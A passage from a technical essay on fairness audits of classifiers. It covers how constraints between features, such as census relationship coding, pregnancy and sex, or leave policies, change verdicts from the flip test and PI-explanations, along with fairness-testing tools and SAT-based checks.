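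The adoption example already involves such a judgement, because Cooper and Bousdira protect the match between the two parents but not the child's match with either. If the auditor instead starts from the races of the three people and follows the arrows, all three features are protected, and the agency has to accept every couple or refuse every couple. "The child matches at least one parent" was universally fair in the previous section only because Cooper and Bousdira protected just the parents' match. They leave such choices to experts in each field, and say that their work does not address what is discriminatory or legally acceptable.

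Choice is a weaker excuse for unequal treatment when the options differ between groups. Grabowicz and colleagues cite earlier research in which the features people perceived as fair tended to be voluntary, like the choice of department. Marriage is voluntary too, but Hay could not choose to marry his partner.

Even a feature that everyone accepts can become a channel for discrimination if there is no limit on its influence. Grabowicz and colleagues show this with a simple model of loans. Some clerks set the interest rate by the formula

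y = b − x₁ − z,

where b is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary, and z is a number for race that is positive for White applicants and negative for others. The clerks ignore x₂, which is positive for wealthy neighbourhoods and negative for others. A lender then trains a model to imitate the clerks but withholds the column for race. If salary is unrelated to race and neighbourhood has a correlation of r with it, the model learns

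ŷ = b − x₁ − r·x₂.

Neighbourhood did not affect the clerks' decisions, but it now affects everyone's rate, and the more closely it tracks race, the larger the effect. Banks once used neighbourhoods in this way to refuse loans to particular racial groups, a practice known as redlining. The model passes the audit if the auditor has accepted neighbourhood as a resolving variable, perhaps because it affects the value of a house.

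Grabowicz and colleagues propose removing the influence of race while keeping every other feature's influence at the level it had before. In this example, that gives b − x₁, in which neighbourhood has no effect. The proposal requires a reasonable estimate of each feature's earlier influence, which a lender may not have. But it addresses a gap in explanations that only list features, such as {salary, neighbourhood}. An auditor can learn from that list that neighbourhood mattered to a decision, but not whether it mattered for a good reason or because it had replaced race.

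### Features that are part of what sex is

All of these causal methods assume that sex is separate from its effects. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject that assumption, arguing that many of the features in a typical causal graph partly constitute sex as a social category rather than result from it. Being unmarried is part of what it means to be a bachelor, not a cause of it. In the same way, the roles and expectations that a society attaches to women may be part of what it means to be a woman there.

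If some features are part of what sex is, causal arrows from sex to those features are hard to justify. An arrow from sex to a feature implies that one could in principle change sex alone and see the feature respond. That experiment is impossible when the feature is part of sex, just as nobody can make a married man a bachelor to test whether this causes him to become unmarried. Resolving variables have the same problem. An auditor who treats department as a resolving variable compares a woman and a man who applied to the same department. If the pressures that steer women towards some subjects are part of what being a woman involves, this comparison has already removed some of what the auditor wanted to study.

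In an easy case like pension age, it may matter little whether a feature is an effect of sex or partly constitutes it. One could say that being a woman of 61 caused Mrs James to be pensionable, or that being pensionable at 61 was part of the legal status of being a woman in Britain at the time. Either way, the auditor should let pensionable status change along with sex, as Lord Bridge did. Department choice is harder. If it is an effect of sex, the auditor can ask whether that effect is acceptable. If it partly constitutes sex, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the auditor has to ask directly what it would mean to treat women fairly in admissions, which cannot be determined from a graph.

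Despite their objection, an auditor can still run the tests in the earlier sections, which need only a list of protected features, not an account of where the list came from. The auditor can put a constitutive feature on the list without drawing an arrow to it. But the objection does undermine the hope of deriving the list from a causal graph without a judgement about what sex or race is. Two competent auditors could therefore agree on every constraint and every decision and still disagree about whether a rule is fair, because one protects a feature that the other does not.

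## Where do constraints come from, and what if they are wrong?

Auditors can also disagree about the constraints. Cooper and Bousdira assume that the auditor knows them in advance, either from how the data is encoded or from established rules in the field. In practice, someone has to list the constraints, and a false one excludes real people from the audit. The way a constraint is likely to fail depends on its source.

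| Origin | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data encoding | Each record has exactly one race | The form has no place for some people |
| Logic | If the child matches both parents, they match each other | A definition behind it is too simple |
| Biology | Only women can be pregnant | The column for sex records something else, or a clerk makes a mistake |
| Law or company policy | Only women may take three months' parental leave | Someone changes the rule or makes an exception |
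| Regularity in data | No single woman has borrowed money for a car | The next customer is an exception |

Constraints that come from how data is encoded are usually the safest. Researchers often test fairness methods on Adult, a set of 48,842 records from a 1994 US household survey. Adult stores education twice, as one of 16 labels and as a number of years, and each label goes with exactly one number. Even this kind of constraint can fail in artificial data. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) reports tests of three programs that learn from Adult and then generate new records. All three produced mismatched pairs of label and number, one of them in 61% of its records. An auditor who tests a classifier on artificial records should therefore first check that the records satisfy the constraints.

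Other rules can sound certain but have exceptions. Cooper and Amgoud give the example "if it rains, then the road is certainly wet", but a road in a tunnel stays dry.

### Mining rules from a data set

An auditor with hundreds of columns may not know all the constraints between them. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describe a way to find them automatically with a MaxSAT solver. This is a program that takes a list of conditions and a list of preferences, and looks for a solution that meets every condition and as many preferences as possible. The method has five steps:

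1. Remove the column that contains the decision, leaving only the features.
2. Pick one value of one feature, such as "husband" in the relationship column, and treat it as the thing to predict.
3. Have the solver find a short if-then rule that predicts this value and that no record contradicts. Every condition in the rule must be necessary.
4. Save the rule and block it, along with any rewording of it, so that the solver has to find a new one. For example, "if married and male, then husband" means the same as "if male and not a husband, then not married".
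5. Repeat until no rules remain or the search reaches a set limit, then move on to the next value.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with six records from a simplified version of Adult. They describe three wives, one husband, and two men who are separated or have never married. The method finds these rules, among others:

- If husband, then married.
- If wife, then married.
- If married and male, then husband.
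- If married and female, then wife.

These look sensible, but the same six records are also consistent with "every professional is a woman", because the only two professionals are women. An auditor who adopted that rule would treat male professionals as impossible and so have no man to compare with a female professional. Even "if married and male, then husband" may fail in the full data, where a married man who lives with his parents could appear as "own child".

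A larger data set eliminates many accidental rules. Yu and colleagues mined rules from 62 versions of 24 public data sets and checked them against records that had not been used for mining. The rules were 99.08% accurate on average.

This accuracy can overstate how reliable a rule is, because it also counts people to whom the rule does not apply. Suppose 1,000 test records include two pilots, a man and a woman. The rule "every pilot is a man" is wrong about half the pilots, but its accuracy is 99.9% because only one record in 1,000 breaks it.

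Small errors also add up over many rules. The method found an average of 2,116 rules per data set. If 1% of people break each of 2,000 rules, the average person breaks 20. Treating all the rules as constraints would classify at least 1% of real people as impossible, and could do so for nearly everyone if the exceptions are spread evenly. Yu and colleagues suggest discarding rules that do poorly on test records, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

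More data will not help if a regularity is the result of discrimination. If an employer never promotes women, every manager in its records is a man. An auditor who accepts "every manager is a man" as a constraint cannot compare any manager with a hypothetical female manager, so all decisions about managers pass the constrained flip test. A rule mined from data is a useful suggestion, but someone who knows the field should confirm it before an auditor uses it to rule out comparisons.

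### Rare or impossible?

Platzer and Krchova (2022), in *Rule-adhering synthetic data*, point out that neither a person nor an algorithm can tell from data alone whether a missing combination is impossible or just rare. Statistics can only put an upper bound on how common it is. If a random sample of n records contains no exceptions to a rule, exceptions could still make up as much as about 3/n of the population, at 95% confidence. For a sample the size of the Adult dataset, that is one person in 16,000, or more than 15,000 adults in the United States today.

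Platzer and Krchova count four exceptions in the Adult dataset to the rule that husbands are male and wives are female, and conclude that such cases seem to be possible but very rare. The four records could also be clerical errors, and the data don't show which explanation is right. A solver that accepts only rules without exceptions would reject this rule if its input included any of the four records, whereas many human experts would have listed it as a constraint.

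Platzer and Krchova nevertheless assumed that the rule was valid, and used it to show how a program can generate artificial records that obey given rules. They trained the program on 2,000 real records and had it generate 100,000 new ones. When the program had no rules to follow, 0.06% of its records broke this one, but none did when they enforced the rule during generation. They think users of the artificial data benefit because they can be more confident in the rule. This is a danger for an auditor, because a solver could "discover" a rule that someone had put into the data by hand.

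The US Census Bureau edited real people's answers in a similar way. Same-sex marriage breaks the rule that spouses are of different sexes, but not the rule "husband implies male", since a husband married to a man is still male. *The Measurement of Same Sex Unmarried Partner Couples* (2024) describes how the bureau treated a same-sex "husband/wife" in the 1990 census as a logical contradiction and in most cases changed that person's sex. In the 2000 census, it kept the sex and changed the relationship to "unmarried partner". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Unbinding the Ties* reports that changing the relationship was also by far the more common edit in the bureau's surveys.

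So a solver could have found that spouses are always of different sexes, no matter how many couples had reported being of the same sex. A lender's auditor who accepted that rule would treat married same-sex couples as impossible and never check how the lender's classifier handles their applications, even though they are a minority that a fairness audit should protect.

But many of the apparent exceptions were mistakes. In *Implementation of the Revised Relationship to Householder Item*, Walker, Kreider and Taylor looked for people whose recorded sex did not match their first name, using only names that belong to one sex at least 95% of the time. In the 2013 American Community Survey, 44.0% of same-sex married couples included someone with such a mismatch. By 2019, after a shift to online forms with automatic checks and a redesigned question, the figure was 3.2%.

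The errors had such a large effect because different-sex couples are far more numerous. If 1% of married couples are same-sex and one in 200 different-sex couples ticks a wrong box, about a third of the couples recorded as same-sex are really different-sex. But a constraint is false if even one exception is real, however many others are errors. An auditor who suspects an error should correct that record and keep the combination in the audit unless there is another reason to think it impossible.

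### A child of mixed race

The constraint in the adoption example follows logically from the assumption that everyone has exactly one race. Many data sets build in this assumption. For example, the Adult data set, as distributed by the UCI Machine Learning Repository, has five values for race, and each record has just one of them.

Suppose instead that a child can have more than one race, and that two people match if they share a race. A child who is both Black and White then matches a Black parent and a White parent who do not match each other, so the input (1, 1, 0) is possible. Cooper and Bousdira do not consider this case. Allowing this input changes the verdict on the same-race couple at (1, 1, 1), whose acceptance was unfair when everyone had one race.

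The agency's rule accepts the couple at (1, 1, 0), because the child matches both parents. Over the six inputs now feasible, s = 1 still guarantees acceptance, and it covers (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Together, s1 = 1 and s2 = 1 also guarantee acceptance, and they cover (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Neither reason covers all of the other's cases, so both are PI-explanations and the decision is existentially fair.

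If parents can also be mixed-race, the last two inputs become possible. For example, suppose the first parent is White, the second is Black and White, and the child is Black. The parents match each other, but the child matches only the second, which gives (0, 1, 1). Swapping the parents gives (1, 0, 1). The rule rejects both couples, so s = 1 no longer guarantees acceptance.

| Who can have more than one race | Feasible inputs | PI-explanations for (1, 1, 1) | Verdict |
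|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | {s} | unfair |
| Children | 6 | {s}, {s1, s2} | existentially fair |
| Children and parents | 8 | {s1, s2} | universally fair |

In the last case, the auditor who counted all eight rows was right about this couple. The refusal of the mixed-race couple at (1, 0, 0) is still unfair with six feasible inputs and becomes existentially fair with eight.

### Pregnancy and the column for sex

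Whether a data set can contain a pregnant man depends on what its sex column records. This might be sex at birth, the sex on a legal document or self-reported gender. Some transgender men, who were registered as female at birth and live as men, become pregnant. In Britain, Freddy McConnell was legally male when he gave birth in 2018, and the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the birth register must list him as the child's mother.

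Stroumsa and colleagues described another case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. A hospital had listed a transgender man as male, and when he arrived with abdominal pain, staff did not treat his case as urgent. He was pregnant, and the baby was stillborn.

Coding errors can produce the same combination. In a 2012 letter to the *BMJ*, Brennan and colleagues pointed out that English hospital data for 2009–10 included about 17,000 male admissions to obstetric services. Most of these were presumably errors.

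Some data quality checks treat every mismatch between sex and diagnosis as an error. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026) lists cancers that only women should have, such as cervical cancer, and cancers that only men should have, such as prostate cancer. This check is reasonable for synthetic records if the real ones follow the same rule. If it were used to filter real patient data, it could remove the record of a transgender man with cervical cancer.

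In *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered whether "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 includes a trans woman with a certificate that changes her legal sex. The court held unanimously that "sex" in the Act means biological sex. It reasoned in part that the Act protects women from pregnancy discrimination and that only biological women can become pregnant. If a certificate changed a person's sex under the Act, a pregnant trans man with a certificate would count as a man and lose this protection. The court also stressed that the Act separately protects trans people from discrimination because of gender reassignment.

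Supporters of the ruling argue that protections based on sex need a biological definition to work. Critics argue that the ruling disregards the legal sex of people with certificates, and that the law could protect pregnant trans men in other ways. The ruling interprets one Act and does not change what an employer's database contains, so an auditor does not need to settle this dispute. If the sex column records biological sex for everyone, a pregnant man in the data is an error. If it records legal sex or reported gender, even for some people, "only women can be pregnant" may have real exceptions.

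The employer pays a bonus to anyone who met their goals and is either female or not pregnant. If pregnant men are impossible, every bonus is universally fair. But if the employer's data list a pregnant trans man as male, the formula denies him a bonus even though he met his goals. He is then a genuine witness, and with both sex and pregnancy protected, every bonus the employer pays is unfair. An auditor who kept the constraint that rules out pregnant men would wrongly judge these bonuses fair.

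### When laws and policies change

Leave rules change often. Spain increased fathers' leave from five weeks in 2018 to sixteen in 2021, the same as mothers'. In the earlier example of a company that pays a bonus to every man and no woman, only women could take three months' leave, so the constrained flip test had no man to compare with a woman who had taken it. If the law changes, the test can compare her with a man who took the same leave and got the bonus. An auditor using an old list of constraints would leave out that comparison and judge the decision fair. The PI-explanation is {female} under both laws, so the decision is unfair by that standard whichever law applies.

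Official data can keep satisfying a constraint after the constraint has become false. *Counting Households Containing Same-Sex Couples* explains that the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996 restricted federal data on marriage to unions of one man and one woman, until the US Supreme Court struck it down in 2013. Until then, the Census Bureau recoded same-sex married couples as unmarried partners even in states that recognised their marriages, according to The Hamilton Project. The annual supplement to the Current Population Survey did not include same-sex spouses until 2019, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Evolution of Data Collection for Same-Sex Married Couple Households*.

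A company policy needs particular care, because the company under audit wrote it and can change it. In the home-working example, only the leave policy stops part-time men from taking leave both before and after a birth. Before treating that combination as impossible, an auditor should check that managers never make exceptions. The policy may also be unfair in itself, since full-time men can take both periods of leave.

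### Which constraints does a verdict depend on?

One safeguard is to report which constraints an explanation needs. Yu and colleagues give an algorithm that finds them. It first checks whether the explanation guarantees the decision without any constraints. If the explanation does not, the algorithm removes the constraints one at a time, putting one back only if the explanation no longer guarantees the decision without it. The constraints that remain are all necessary, although a different order of removal can produce a different list.

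Take the part-time woman who took leave both before and after a birth and may not work from home. The explanation for her refusal was {female, part-time}, and the leave policy imposes three constraints:

- A: a woman who took leave before the birth also took it after.
- B: a woman who took leave after the birth also took it before.
- C: no part-time man took leave both before and after.

Without A, a part-time woman could have taken leave only before the birth. The company's rule would let her work from home, so {female, part-time} would no longer guarantee refusal. B is necessary for the same reason. C concerns only men, so the algorithm reports only A and B.

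But the verdict of unfairness also depends on C. The reason {part-time, before, after} is fair because it does not include sex. The reason {female, part-time} displaced it only because, under C, everyone who works part-time and takes both periods is a woman. If part-time men can take both periods, the rule refuses them too. The fair reason then covers people whom {female, part-time} does not, so it becomes a PI-explanation. The algorithm misses this because it checks only whether an explanation guarantees the decision, not whether it displaces another one.

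A second safeguard is therefore to repeat the whole audit without each doubtful constraint. The table shows the results for this refusal.

| Constraint dropped | PI-explanations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | {female, part-time} | unfair |
| A | {part-time, before, after}, {female, part-time, after} | existentially fair |
| B | {part-time, before, after}, {female, part-time, before} | existentially fair |
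| C | {part-time, before, after}, {female, part-time} | existentially fair |

An auditor who is unsure of the policy can report that the refusal is unfair if all three constraints hold, and at least existentially fair if any of them fails. Dropping any two constraints makes the refusal universally fair, but an auditor who drops only one at a time would miss this.

With the constrained flip test, an auditor can drop all the doubtful constraints at once, and a decision that still passes will pass whichever of them are true. Dropping a constraint can change a verdict based on PI-explanations in either direction, so the auditor has to test every combination of doubtful constraints. Three constraints give eight combinations, and ten give 1,024. A solver may find about 2,000 rules in a single data set, which is too many to test this way, so the auditor needs a much shorter list that someone has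 checked by hand.

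## What do tests on real classifiers show?

Cooper and Bousdira prove theorems and work through small examples but report no experiments. To measure how often constraints matter in practice, a researcher would have to judge the decisions of trained classifiers twice, once over all inputs and once over the feasible ones, and count the verdicts that change. No published study appears to have done this. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on explanations, which did not single out protected features, and from fairness tests, most of which had no trusted list of constraints.

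### Shorter reasons and larger changes

Yu and colleagues mined if-then rules from data sets and measured how using those rules as constraints affects explanations. They trained three kinds of classifier on the same 62 data-set versions: decision lists, which apply if-then rules in order; boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees; and binarized neural networks, which use two-valued weights.

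For each test record, the researchers looked for the smallest sufficient reason and the smallest set of features that someone would have to change to alter the decision. The table gives the averages for decision lists on four data sets. COMPAS and Recidivism both concern reoffending.

| Data set | Features in smallest reason, without constraints | With constraints | Features in smallest change, without constraints | With constraints |
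|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| COMPAS | 5.65 | 3.74 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

The other classifiers showed the same pattern. On Adult, the average size of the smallest reason fell from 5.02 features to 2.84 for boosted trees and from 7.51 to 3.00 for the neural networks. Across these four data sets, the effect was weakest for boosted trees on Lending, where the average fell only from 1.99 to 1.80.

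A shorter reason can mean one fewer false alarm, as in the training-course example, but constraints can also create new unfair reasons, as they did for the adoption agency. An auditor therefore can't work out from the average length how many verdicts would change, or in which direction.

The results for the smallest change are closer to the flip test. Without constraints, changing one feature was enough to alter practically every Adult prediction. With constraints, the average smallest change rose to 1.60 features, so for some predictions no single change produces a possible person who gets a different decision. This is true of at most 60% of the predictions, because each of them needs at least two changes. For COMPAS, the limit is 15%. Changing only someone's sex is a single-feature change, so some of the changes that the constraints ruled out could be false alarms in a fairness audit. But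 they could instead be changes to occupation or working hours, and some of the mined rules are probably accidents of the data.

Constraints also affect how often other tools' explanations count as correct. Yu and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME, which score each feature's contribution to a prediction, and Anchor, which gives an if-then rule. For SHAP and LIME, they treated the features whose scores supported the prediction as the explanation. An explanation of a prediction counted as correct if the feature values it named guaranteed that prediction. The table shows the share of correct explanations, first when the guarantee had to hold for all inputs and then when it had to hold only for inputs that satisfy the mined rules.

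| Tool | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| Anchor | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

The tools gave the same explanations both times. Many of these explanations had seemed wrong only because of counterexamples that broke a mined rule. But most of the correct explanations included more features than necessary. A SHAP explanation that includes sex can be correct even if the other values in it already guarantee the prediction, so an auditor would need to shorten it before calling the decision unfair. The 92% doesn't measure how often SHAP would get a fairness verdict right.

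### Credit for a feature that a rule never uses

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which are subject to the dispute described earlier over whether such scores should ignore links between features. The training course example shows why this dispute matters. Suppose that 20% of people are unemployed, 10% are on maternity leave from a job, and the rest are at work. An unemployed applicant is certain to get the course free, compared with 20% of people overall, so the two features must share the credit for the difference of 80 percentage points.

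The Shapley value of "not on leave" is the average of what it adds when it becomes known first and what it adds when it becomes known second. The answer depends on the method:

- If the method breaks the links, learning "not on leave" first adds nothing, since it still assumes a 20% chance of being unemployed. Under the long rule, "not employed" alone gives a 90% chance of a free course, because the method imagines that 10% of unemployed people are on leave. Learning "not on leave" second then adds 10 points, so the average is 5.
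- If the method keeps the links, learning "not on leave" first raises the chance from 20% to 22.2%, because two in nine of the people not on leave are unemployed. Learning it second adds nothing, so the average is 1.1.

| Rule for a free course | Credit for "not on leave", links broken | Credit, links kept |
|---|---|---|
| Not employed and not on leave | 5 points | 1.1 points |
| Not employed | 0 points | 1.1 points |

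The two rules make the same decision about every real person, but the method that breaks the links between features gives the rules different scores because it also considers a person who could not exist. The method that keeps the links gives both rules the same score, but it assigns some credit to maternity leave even under the short rule, which does not use leave. Critics of that method object to this kind of credit.

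In a fairness audit, though, it can also be a mistake to give no credit to a feature the rule doesn't use. The home-working rule never mentions sex, so a method that breaks the links gives sex a score of zero. Yet sex decides which part-time employees who took leave may work from home. For the training course, the only PI-explanation under both rules is {not employed}, but each method gives maternity leave a nonzero score under at least one of them. A protected feature's score therefore doesn't prove that a decision is fair when it is zero or unfair when it is positive.

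Testing a model only on realistic inputs can also change which features appear most important. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues built a version of LIME that uses only inputs that satisfy given constraints. They applied it to a model that predicts whether a bank's customers will take out a term deposit. For one customer, adding four constraints changed two of the five most important features. The number of contacts in the current campaign and whether the customer had a personal loan replaced the number of earlier contacts and the outcome of the last campaign.

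Two of the constraints made sense. For example, a customer the bank has never contacted can't have a date of last contact. The other two were doubtful; one assumed that every student is unmarried and under 35. Shrotri and colleagues also note that a user can't tell from the two lists which explanation is better. More generally, explanation tools that test a model on unrealistic inputs can give misleading results because of how the model behaves on those inputs.

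### Tools that invent test cases

The problem of impossible people arises more directly in fairness-testing tools, because many of them generate the people they test. Galhotra and colleagues built one of the first, Themis, in 2017. It generates inputs at random and checks whether changing a protected feature changes the output. Random testing often finds few failures, so later tools search for inputs that cause them. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes the usual method, which starts with two records that differ only in the protected feature and then alters the other features in both until the model treats the two differently.

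Either stage can produce an impossible person. The swap can produce a female husband, and the later alterations can produce someone whose education label doesn't match their years of schooling.

One response is to generate more realistic people. *Latent Imitator* (2023) describes a tool that trains a generator on real records, then searches for generated people near the line between acceptance and refusal. In tests of neural networks on four data sets, the tool found an average of about 150,000 failures of the flip test per run, with a limit of one hour and a million test cases. Its failures scored between 80% and 83% for resemblance to the original data, compared with between 41% and 74% for those from six older tools.

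These scores measure how well the spread of values in each column, and the relations between pairs of columns, match the real data. They don't measure how many of the failures involved impossible people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the people are impossible. The new tool's last step also changes only the protected feature, so it can generate a realistic record of a husband and then change the sex to female while leaving "husband" in place.

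The same study measured how often the neural networks failed the flip test on random inputs and on real records.

| Data and protected feature | Random inputs that fail | Real records that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 7.1% | 16.3% |
| Adult, age | 10.7% | 26.9% |
| German credit, sex | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| German credit, age | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| Bank marketing, age | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| Medical spending, sex | 7.8% | 11.7% |

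In these tests, random inputs understated unfairness, by more than half in the two Adult rows. This can happen when a model is inconsistent about ordinary applicants but consistent about people who don't resemble anyone in the data. The figures for real records could still include false alarms, because the swapped version of a real record may be impossible.

Random inputs may be good enough for ranking models. *FairLay-ML*, by Yu and colleagues (a different team from the one that mined constraints), compared Themis's scores for the fairest and least fair models in each of 24 cases. Themis measured more discrimination in the less fair model in 20 of them, even though it sampled evenly from all combinations of features. This is some reassurance for a developer choosing between two models, but much less useful to an applicant who wants to know about one decision.

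In *TabChange*, Dahal, Lei and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting impossible test cases. They mined rules from several data sets, changed protected features in test records, and checked how many of the changed records obeyed every rule. All of them did after a plain swap of race on Adult or COMPAS, and 99.4% did after a swap of sex on COMPAS. On the German credit data, only 45% did after a swap of sex, and 43% after a swap of age.

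The German result comes from just 1,000 records, and rules mined from so few people often hold only by chance. Dahal and colleagues don't report how many of the original test records obeyed the rules, so we can't tell how many violations the swap caused. They also counted all swapped records, not just those for which the model changed its decision, so the share of reported discrimination cases that involve impossible people remains unknown.

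Their results show that a weak statistical link is poor evidence that a swap is safe. The tool makes a plain swap when no other feature reveals much about the protected one. Sex and age in the German data easily met this condition, yet more than half of the swapped records broke a rule. As the adoption example showed, features can be linked in combination even when each pair looks nearly unrelated.

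### Changing related features as well

A test can avoid some impossible combinations of features by changing other features along with the protected one. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) does this for rule-based programs by flipping the protected feature and updating the features that depend on it. TabChange trains a neural network to make the adjustments when other features are strongly linked to the protected one. After it changed sex in the Adult dataset, 99.8% of the records satisfied the rules mined from the data.

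Other methods rely on real people from the other group. *FlipTest* (2019) uses optimal transport to pair members of two groups so that the total difference within pairs is as small as possible, then looks for pairs that the model treats differently. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that changing a borrower's race but not their zip code may describe someone rare or absent in the population. It instead compares borrowers with real people of another race who have similar finances. A real person's combination of features is certainly possible, but people matched on finances may differ in other ways that matter.

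The choice of comparison can change the verdict for many people. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) shows this with about 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. One method compares each woman with the 15 women and 15 men whose salary and bank balance are most like hers. It flags her case if the lender refused more of those women than men, which happened for 55 women.

The second method first estimates what a woman's salary and balance would have been if she were a man, then looks for men with similar finances. For a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,948, it looks for men with about 50,796 and 13,852. It flagged 288 women, including all of the original 55, so the verdict changed for 233, or 14% of the women. In most of these 233 cases, the lender had also refused nearly all the men with finances like the woman's own.

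This is the closest published result to a count of reversed verdicts, but it concerns a different kind of dependence. In the simulation, sex influenced salary but did not rule out any combination of the two, and the researchers had deliberately built in a bias against women. Accounting for the influence of sex added cases, whereas a logical constraint can only remove witnesses from the flip test.

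Even when protected features do change a decision, the person may not be worse off. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that protected features changed 8.0% of decisions on Adult, but only 0.9% of all decisions were cases where someone would have advanced without those features' influence. An auditor who reported only the first figure could make it seem that nearly nine times as many people were harmed. On COMPAS, the two figures were almost the same, at 2.7% and 2.65%.

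### Patients and applicants described in text

Auditors of language models often run a flip test by rewriting a person's description. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but different descriptions of the patient's background. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income.

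This design works well for income and a broken wrist. It is harder to use for sex, because a medical history can contain facts that apply almost entirely to one sex. If an auditor changes "woman" to "man" in a note about an ovarian cyst, the model may respond differently because the note now looks like a mistake. The patient could also be a trans man, in which case the note is correct and the model should be able to handle it. A similar problem arises if an auditor changes the name on a résumé from Emily to James but keeps a year of maternity leave.

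Checking that the text reads well is not enough to prevent this. *GenFair* (2025), which generates pairs of test cases for language models, helps judge their quality using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Perplexity can expose clumsy wording, but a fluent sentence can still describe a patient who could not exist.

The auditor could drop notes about sex-specific conditions, but then the audit would not cover how the model treats women with ovarian disease. These patients, like the woman who took three months' parental leave, have no counterpart of the other sex, so it would be better to report them separately and assess the advice they receive on its merits.

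### Audits of group outcomes

Many audits measure the gap between groups by comparing how often each gets a good outcome, without using invented people. According to *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025), tools that generate test cases typically report that discriminatory cases exist, but not whether a gap between groups is statistically significant.

A program that checks fairness can still go wrong if it calculates the rates from a formula instead of counting real decisions. For example, say the employer pays a bonus to anyone who met their goals and is recorded as male or as female. Half the staff are men, and everyone met their goals. A program that treats the "male" and "female" columns as unrelated will assume that half of the people who are not male are not female either. It will calculate a bonus rate of 100% for men and 50% for everyone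 else, although every employee gets the bonus.

Ghosh, Basu and Meel addressed this problem in 2022 with a verification tool for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The tool models the links between features with a Bayesian network, a graph that shows how the probability of each feature depends on others. If the calculation included the link between the two columns in this example, the bonus rate would be 100% for both groups.

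A simpler test is to count recorded outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Audits normally use historical data, but the city's rules allow test data if there is too little historical data.

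*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies audits that query a model on people drawn from the real population. Its measure is the largest difference in average outcome between any two groups. Rare combinations of features barely affect this measure, and impossible ones do not affect it at all. An auditor can therefore calculate it without a list of constraints if the records are accurate.

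However, equal rates can hide the kind of unfairness that the home-working rule produces. Suppose the company has 100 women and 100 men, with these leave records:

| Employees | Women | Men | May they work from home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, took leave | 30 | 20 | yes |
| Part-time, took leave | 20 | 10 | men only |
| Took no leave | 50 | 70 | no |

The company allows 30 of the women and 30 of the men to work from home. If an auditor applied New York's calculation to these decisions, the ratio would be a perfect 1.0. But among part-time employees who took leave, the company allows all ten men and none of the 20 women to do so.

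## How can an audit be run over feasible inputs, and when is a cheap test enough?

To find cases like those 20 part-time women, an auditor has to examine individual decisions over the feasible inputs. Working out the PI-explanations of every decision can take far too much computation, but a cheaper test often gives the same verdict. Cooper and Bousdira's results suggest this order of work:

1. List the constraints, and mark any doubtful ones so that the audit can cover both possibilities.
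2. Check which features each constraint links: only protected ones, only unprotected ones, or some of each.
3. Run the constrained flip test on the whole classifier. If it fails, at least one decision has no fair explanation, and the classifier is unfair.
4. If it passes and no constraint links protected to unprotected features, every decision is universally fair and the audit is over.
5. If it passes but some constraint does link them, examine the explanations for people whose unprotected values reveal a protected one. The flip test may have had nobody to compare them with.

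### One question for a solver

A SAT solver is a program that either finds values for the yes/no variables in a formula that make it true or proves that there are none. Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues, in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning?* (2020), expressed the ordinary flip test for a whole classifier as a single SAT problem. Cooper and Bousdira add the constraints, so the problem becomes whether any two feasible inputs have the same unprotected values but get different decisions.

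To write the question as a formula, the auditor makes two copies of every feature, one for each person. In the training-course example, e₁ and m₁ represent whether the first person is employed and whether they are on maternity leave, and e₂ and m₂ do the same for the second. We can assume that the first person gets the free course, since the order of the two doesn't matter.

| Condition | Formula |
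|---|---|
| The first person gets the free course | not e₁ and not m₁ |
| The second person does not | e₂ or m₂ |
| They have the same unprotected values | e₁ = e₂ |
| Both people are possible | (e₁ or not m₁) and (e₂ or not m₂) |

The first line makes e₁ false, so the third makes e₂ false too. The second line then requires m₂ to be true, but the last line forbids this, because nobody without a job can be on maternity leave. No values satisfy all four lines, so the rule passes. Without the last line, the solver would return an unemployed person on maternity leave as the witness.

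For the company that pays a bonus to every man and no woman, the solver would find a man and a woman, neither of whom has taken the three months' leave. Anyone can check this result by running the classifier on both. A pass is harder to check, because it means that no such pair exists. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) explains that solvers can produce a proof of that answer, which a small, formally verified program then checks, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the solver. But the proof applies only to the formula, so it won't expose a false constraint or a mistake in translating the classifier into the formula.

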